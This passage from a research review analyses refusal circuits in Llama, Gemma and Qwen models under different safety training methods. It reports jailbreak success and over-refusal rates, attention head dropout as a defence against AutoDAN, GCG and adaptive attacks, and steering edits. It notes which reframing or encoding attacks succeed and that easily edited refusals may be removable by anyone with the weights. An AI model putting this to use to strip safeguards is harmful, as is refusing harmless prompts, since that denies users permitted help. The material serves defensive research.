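They then looked for the components behind each model's refusals. They patched whole layers, selected the five with the largest effects, and patched the MLPs and leading attention heads in those layers. A positive effect means that the component supports refusal, and a negative one means that it works against refusal. The table also shows how often each model answered jailbreak prompts harmfully and how often it refused harmless prompts that look dangerous:

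| Model | Training | Jailbreak success | Over-refusal | Largest effects among tested components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 47.8% | 59.6% | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 44.2% | 36.0% | Similar for all components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
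| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | Similar for all components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 35.3% | 62.4% | MLPs in the top layers (positive) |
| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

The training method makes a clear difference in Llama and Gemma, but the base model matters too. Qwen relies mainly on MLP layers after all three kinds of training. Its most influential head under ORPO has an effect of only +0.19. This agrees with the earlier patching experiment on Qwen3-8B, in which later MLP layers accounted for most of the shift towards refusal.

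Llama's dominant attention head works against refusal, so removing it should make refusal more likely. This is easy to miss because Nguyen and colleagues describe the supervised model's circuit as dominated by attention and compare it with Huang and colleagues' finding that safety depends on a small number of heads. Training with reasoning reduced the head's effect from −0.33 to −0.20, and ORPO reduced it to −0.15. These methods may work partly by weakening an obstacle to refusal, rather than by building a new source of it.

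The search is also biased toward the end of the circuit. Patching whole layers had its largest effects late in the network, where much of the decision has already formed, and the researchers examined individual components only in the top five layers. They chose this design to study how the model carries out a refusal, so their results provide little evidence about early heads that detect harm. Two safety training methods could produce different late components while leaving the detection stage almost unchanged.

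The refusal directions give some further evidence that training with reasoning changes the refusal mechanism. In all three base models, the directions produced by ordinary supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction produced by training with reasoning. But the reasoning-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so at the end of the prompt they are about to start reasoning, while the other models are about to refuse or comply. Part of the difference may therefore reflect when the model decides whether to refuse rather than how it decides.

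Several results depend on fairly unstable measurements. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new ranking of components in Gemma correlated with the original at only 0.45 after supervised training and 0.39 after ORPO. The components all had similar effects, so this instability isn't surprising. The rankings for the reasoning-trained Gemma and Llama models were much more stable, at 0.93 and 0.81. On 18 of 256 harmless prompts, the same ORPO-trained Gemma model refused in one run and complied in another. Training each version several times with different random seeds would show how much of the difference between circuits comes from the training method.

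Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the circuits explain which attacks succeed. The supervised Llama and Gemma models were especially vulnerable to role play and other reframing, while the Qwen models were more vulnerable to encoded text. The researchers link the first weakness to attention heads and the second to MLP layers. Gemma doesn't fit this explanation well, because its supervised circuit was spread evenly over both kinds of component. With only three base models, any other difference between them could also explain the pattern.

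### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues made models more resistant to jailbreaks by switching off random heads during training, so that refusal couldn't depend on a few of them. Their method, attention head dropout (AHD), works as follows:

1. In every layer, the method randomly decides whether to keep or drop each head before the layer combines their outputs.
2. It sets the dropped heads' outputs to zero and scales up the others to preserve the expected total. If the dropout rate is 0.5, it doubles them.
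3. It updates the weights to make the desired reply more likely with the remaining heads.
4. After training, the model uses all its heads again.

Suppose a model needs a refusal signal of at least 3, and dropout during training removes each head's output half the time and doubles the outputs that remain. If one head supplies a signal of 6, the whole signal disappears half the time. If four heads supply 1.5 each, any one of them supplies 3 after doubling, so the signal is too weak only when dropout removes all four, which happens one time in 16. Both arrangements total 6 without dropout, but training with dropout favours the second.

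The researchers used 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, with the original model's own replies as the training targets. If $L$ is the average loss on those replies and $\beta$ is the dropout rate, the training minimises:

$$0.2\, L_{\text{harmful}}(\beta = 0.5) + 0.8\, L_{\text{harmless}}(\beta = 0)$$

The method drops attention heads only on harmful instructions, so the model learns to refuse with different sets of heads but still uses all of them for ordinary requests. Lower dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 could cause overfitting and noticeably reduce general ability.

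The next table shows the results before and after training. The first three columns give the rate of harmful replies under different attacks, and the last two give scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics:

| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 46.4% → 45.6% | 23.0% → 21.4% |
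| Llama-3 | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 65.0% → 63.8% | 75.7% → 75.7% |
| Qwen | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.2% → 53.2% | 50.3% → 49.9% |
| Qwen-2 | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% | 69.9% → 70.0% | 73.2% → 73.0% |

The training reduced the models' abilities only slightly. The largest drop on any of the seven benchmarks was about 2.5 percentage points, for Llama-2 on science questions. Over-refusal was already severe in some models and remained so. Llama-2 refused 79% of a difficult set of harmless prompts before the training and 81% afterwards.

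After training, harmful replies also rose much more slowly as the researchers silenced more of the highest-ranked heads. They take this as evidence that refusal now depends on a wider group of heads. But dropout affects only attention, so training could instead have made the models less sensitive to missing heads by giving the MLP layers a larger role. This is a serious possibility because MLP weights carried most of the transferable refusal behaviour in the weight transplants. Measuring the contributions of heads and MLP layers before and after training would distinguish the two explanations.

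It is also unclear how concentrated refusal is. In each model, Siu and colleagues needed 10 to 13 attention and MLP layers for steering. Steering these components with only 51% to 54% of the residual stream's coordinates still gave 86% to 99% of the full effect.

The result for coordinates is less striking than it seems, because the refusal direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one. The researchers kept the largest coordinates until these accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length. A vector with random, normally distributed coordinates would need about 55% of them to reach the same threshold. As a check, the researchers rotated the direction at random, and the steering effect almost disappeared. But a randomly rotated direction no longer points towards refusal, so it would probably fail to steer the model however many coordinates they kept.

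Spreading refusal across more components could make it harder for developers to correct a model that refuses too often or refuses the wrong requests. Nguyen and colleagues argue that refusal in a safe model should be spread out, separate from general ability and correctable through small edits. They found no training method that achieved all three.

The steering experiments give only limited support to the idea that refusal is harder to correct when it is spread across many components, because steering a single head failed in both models. In the ORPO-trained Gemma model, where many components had similar effects, it did not fix over-refusal. Steering whole layers away from refusal worked better, cutting over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% with only a marginal increase in harmful replies. In the supervised Llama model, where one head had the largest effect, steering that head made the model repeat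 itself.

Huang and colleagues don't test how head dropout affects later correction of refusals. To test this, researchers could train the same model on the same refusals with and without head dropout, then try to reduce over-refusal in both versions with edits of the same size. They should also measure how much each edit weakens refusal of harmful requests. If a model's refusals are easy to correct with small edits, they may be just as easy for anyone with access to its weights to remove.
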